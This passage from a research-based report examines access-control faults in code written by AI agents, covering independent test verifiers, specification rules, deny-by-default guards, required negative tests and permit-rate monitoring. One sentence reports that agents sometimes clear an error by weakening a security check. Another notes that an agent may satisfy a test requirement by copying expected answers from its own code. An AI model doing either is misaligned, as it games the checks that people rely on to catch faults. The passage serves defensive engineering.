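Their experiment does test the value of a separate verifier. A builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote three small services and its own tests for them. Verifiers then wrote more tests in a new conversation, without the builder's reasoning or tests. The researchers ran each set of tests on copies of the services that contained 46 planted faults in total, and repeated the experiment five times.

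| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% |
| Same model in a fresh context, from the specification alone | 90.6% |
| Same model in a fresh context, from the specification and the code | 93.7% |
| Same model in a fresh context, from the specification first and then the code | 95.4% |
| A model from another provider, from the specification first and then the code | 85.1% |

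The combined approach did better than the builder's tests on 11 faults, worse on one and equally well on 34. Many of the 11 involved subtle interactions that the builder had implemented correctly but not tested. On the documents service, for example, the builder's tests never caught a fault that tied a user's place in a list of results to one login session instead of to the user.

Using another provider's model, GPT-5.5, added nothing. But the comparison covered only one pair of models, so the result may reflect a difference in their ability more than the value of using models from different providers.

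The verifiers also had extra time, and those that read the code could see which mutants had survived their tests. Some of the improvement may come from extra effort rather than independence. A more important limitation is that every program the builder wrote was correct. The experiment shows that an independent verifier's tests are better at catching mistakes introduced later, but it doesn't show that the verifier would catch a guard the builder had already reversed.

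Konstantinou and colleagues provide better evidence on that point. In their experiment, models caught more of their own faults when they wrote the tests in a fresh conversation. Blain and Noiseux's self-review experiment suggests the same, although it did not cover access rules.

Independent testing used between 67,000 and 126,000 extra tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) per service and produced false alarms. With the combined approach, a rule that blocked release after any failed test would have stopped 14 of 15 correct programs. Most of the failures came from a defect in the researchers' test software. Even after they fixed it, the rule would have stopped eight of the 15. Only 0.7% of the tests were wrong by then, but one wrong test is enough to block a program. A person therefore needs to see which tests failed and why the builder disputes them, not just that the program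 was blocked.

### Naming the checks in the specification

Models often omit security checks that they can name when asked. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Code*, had 14 models write programs that look up internet addresses. Such a program can guard against forged replies by mixing capital and small letters at random in each question it sends, then rejecting any reply that does not repeat the same pattern. When the researchers asked which security checks such a program needs, 13 of the 14 models named this one. None of the 42 programs the models wrote included it, and the attack it guards against succeeded every time.

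After the researchers added a paragraph to the specification requiring the check, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 34%. Two models still failed to implement the newly required check correctly in any of their programs. The added paragraph apparently did not help with another defence, which the specification already required, and the attack against that defence still succeeded 24% of the time.

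For the invoice page described earlier, the equivalent would be one more sentence: "A customer may open only their own invoices." Someone has to think of the rule, but that takes much less time than finding the missing check in finished code. Relying on developers to remember such sentences in every prompt is risky, given that none of Bappy and colleagues' participants mentioned security at first. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) starts from the premise that if nobody supplies a security requirement, the released program has the model's default behaviour. A project can keep its access rules in a file that the agent reads before every task, so that nobody has to remember them.

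This approach has limits. Li and colleagues studied network protocols, where published standards describe many of the checks, but the rules for an exam app exist only if its owner decides on them. Adding a worked example to a rule already in the specification did not help. The experiment also tested for missing checks, not reversed ones, and a model can still write a named check backwards. A general reminder to write secure code is easier to add, but most answers on LSCBench were still insecure with one.

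A model may also treat a list of checks as complete, since agents apparently followed Deng and colleagues' detailed technical prompt too literally. A specification that lists access rules therefore needs to define what happens in cases they don't cover, and the safest default is to deny access.

### One place for decisions, and refusal by default

In the invented example, the 40 access functions each have their own guard, and each guard has a 2% chance of being reversed, so the chance that at least one is reversed is about 55%. If all 40 functions called one shared guard with the same 2% chance of being reversed, the chance of any reversal would fall to 2%. But a reversal would then affect all 40 functions, so the average number of affected functions would still be 0.8.

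A shared guard lets a reviewer spend all their time on one piece of code. A fault that locks entitled people out of 40 functions is also likely to draw complaints sooner than one that locks them out of a single function. But a shared guard that handles many different rules is more complicated than a guard for one function, so its chance of containing a mistake may be well above 2%.

Each function must still call the shared guard, pass it the right record and act on its result without reversing it. Centralising decisions leaves less logic to read, but a person or tool still has to check the 40 calls.

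Denying access by default makes a forgotten rule easier to notice, because an entitled user who gets an error complains, whereas a stranger who is wrongly let in probably says nothing. It does not help when an explicit rule permits the wrong people. It also creates more errors for agents to fix, and Deng and colleagues found that agents sometimes clear an error by weakening a check. Anyone who adopts this default should therefore have a person approve each new permission.

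None of the experiments in this section tested either measure. The closest support is Santos de Moura and colleagues' comparison of programming languages, in which models made far fewer mistakes checking digital signatures when the library had a safe default. Those mistakes were a different kind of fault, and the languages also differed in other ways.

### Tests required before merging

A team can refuse to merge new code unless it has separate tests that an authorized caller succeeds and that an unauthorized caller is refused. For the 40 access functions, that means at least 80 tests. The requirement should apply to every operation on protected data, not just every guard, because otherwise a function with no guard would need no tests.

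Li and colleagues' results show why functional tests are not enough. In one set-up, Kimi-2.6 wrote three programs for reassembling pieces of network data. All three passed every functional test, but 22 of 25 attacks on them succeeded. The tests checked that the programs could put valid data together and never required them to reject anything. Requiring negative tests, which check that a program rejects invalid input, might prevent such faults, but the researchers did not measure how many, so the case for this requirement still rests mostly on argument.

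An agent can easily satisfy such a requirement badly by copying the expected answers from the code, so the answers should come from the table that a person approved. A tool that replays requests under several identities can then use them to run many of the tests automatically. A minimum mutation score can show whether the tests would detect a later change.

### Watching permit rates after release

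Some faults will get past earlier tests, but a running application produces evidence that those tests could not. A monitor can calculate the share of requests that the code permits for each role and function. In the affected functions of the education app, that share would have been zero for signed-in callers and high for anonymous ones, the opposite of the expected pattern.

The method works much less well for missing checks. Suppose, again with invented figures, that members make 1,000 requests for their own records and five for other people's.

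| Code | Requests permitted | Permit rate for members |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | 1,000 of 1,005 | 99.5% |
| Ownership test reversed | 5 of 1,005 | 0.5% |
| No check | 1,005 of 1,005 | 100% |

Anyone would notice the reversed ownership test, but a missing check only raises the share of permitted requests from 99.5% to 100%, which few people would notice. Separating requests by ownership makes the missing check obvious, because the code permits all five requests for other people's records when it should permit none. To separate them, the monitor has to determine who owns each record without relying on the guard it is checking.

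The monitor should compare the rates with the approved policy, because an alarm that reacts only to changes would miss a guard that was reversed from the start. Rarely used functions, such as account deletion, may never get enough requests for a meaningful rate, so a person should review their refusals individually. The logs also need protection because they show who tried to open what. The main limitations of monitoring are that it finds a fault only after people have used the application and that it helps only if somebody responds.

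### When the owner cannot read the code

Most of these measures depend on someone involved understanding software. Many users of AI app builders do not, and the companies have tended to leave security decisions to them. Lovable drew criticism for this, according to SC Media. Amjad Masad of Replit told Axios that users choose whether their apps are public and can change the setting with one click. A Base44 spokesperson said that two of the apps researchers had described as exposed were public because their owners wanted them to be.

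The companies are right that they cannot know every owner's policy. Only the owner can say whether a page should be public or whether teachers may see each other's exams. But an owner who can't read code has no way to confirm that a guard follows that decision, and a privacy setting for the whole app doesn't reveal a reversed rule inside it. The platform is much better placed to check, because it chooses the model and the defaults and can build one set of tests to run on every app.

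A reasonable division of responsibility would have owners state who should have access and platforms make sure the code enforces it. This division is based on who can prevent the fault, not on who is legally liable. It would raise the platforms' costs, and owners could still give careless answers. An organisation with its own developers can instead assign someone to approve the rules and check the code that enforces them.

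The division also affects how a platform should word its warnings. Owners may not understand "Table `users` has no row-level security policy" well enough to judge it, but they can answer "Anyone on the internet can read the names and email addresses of your 4,538 students. Do you want that?"
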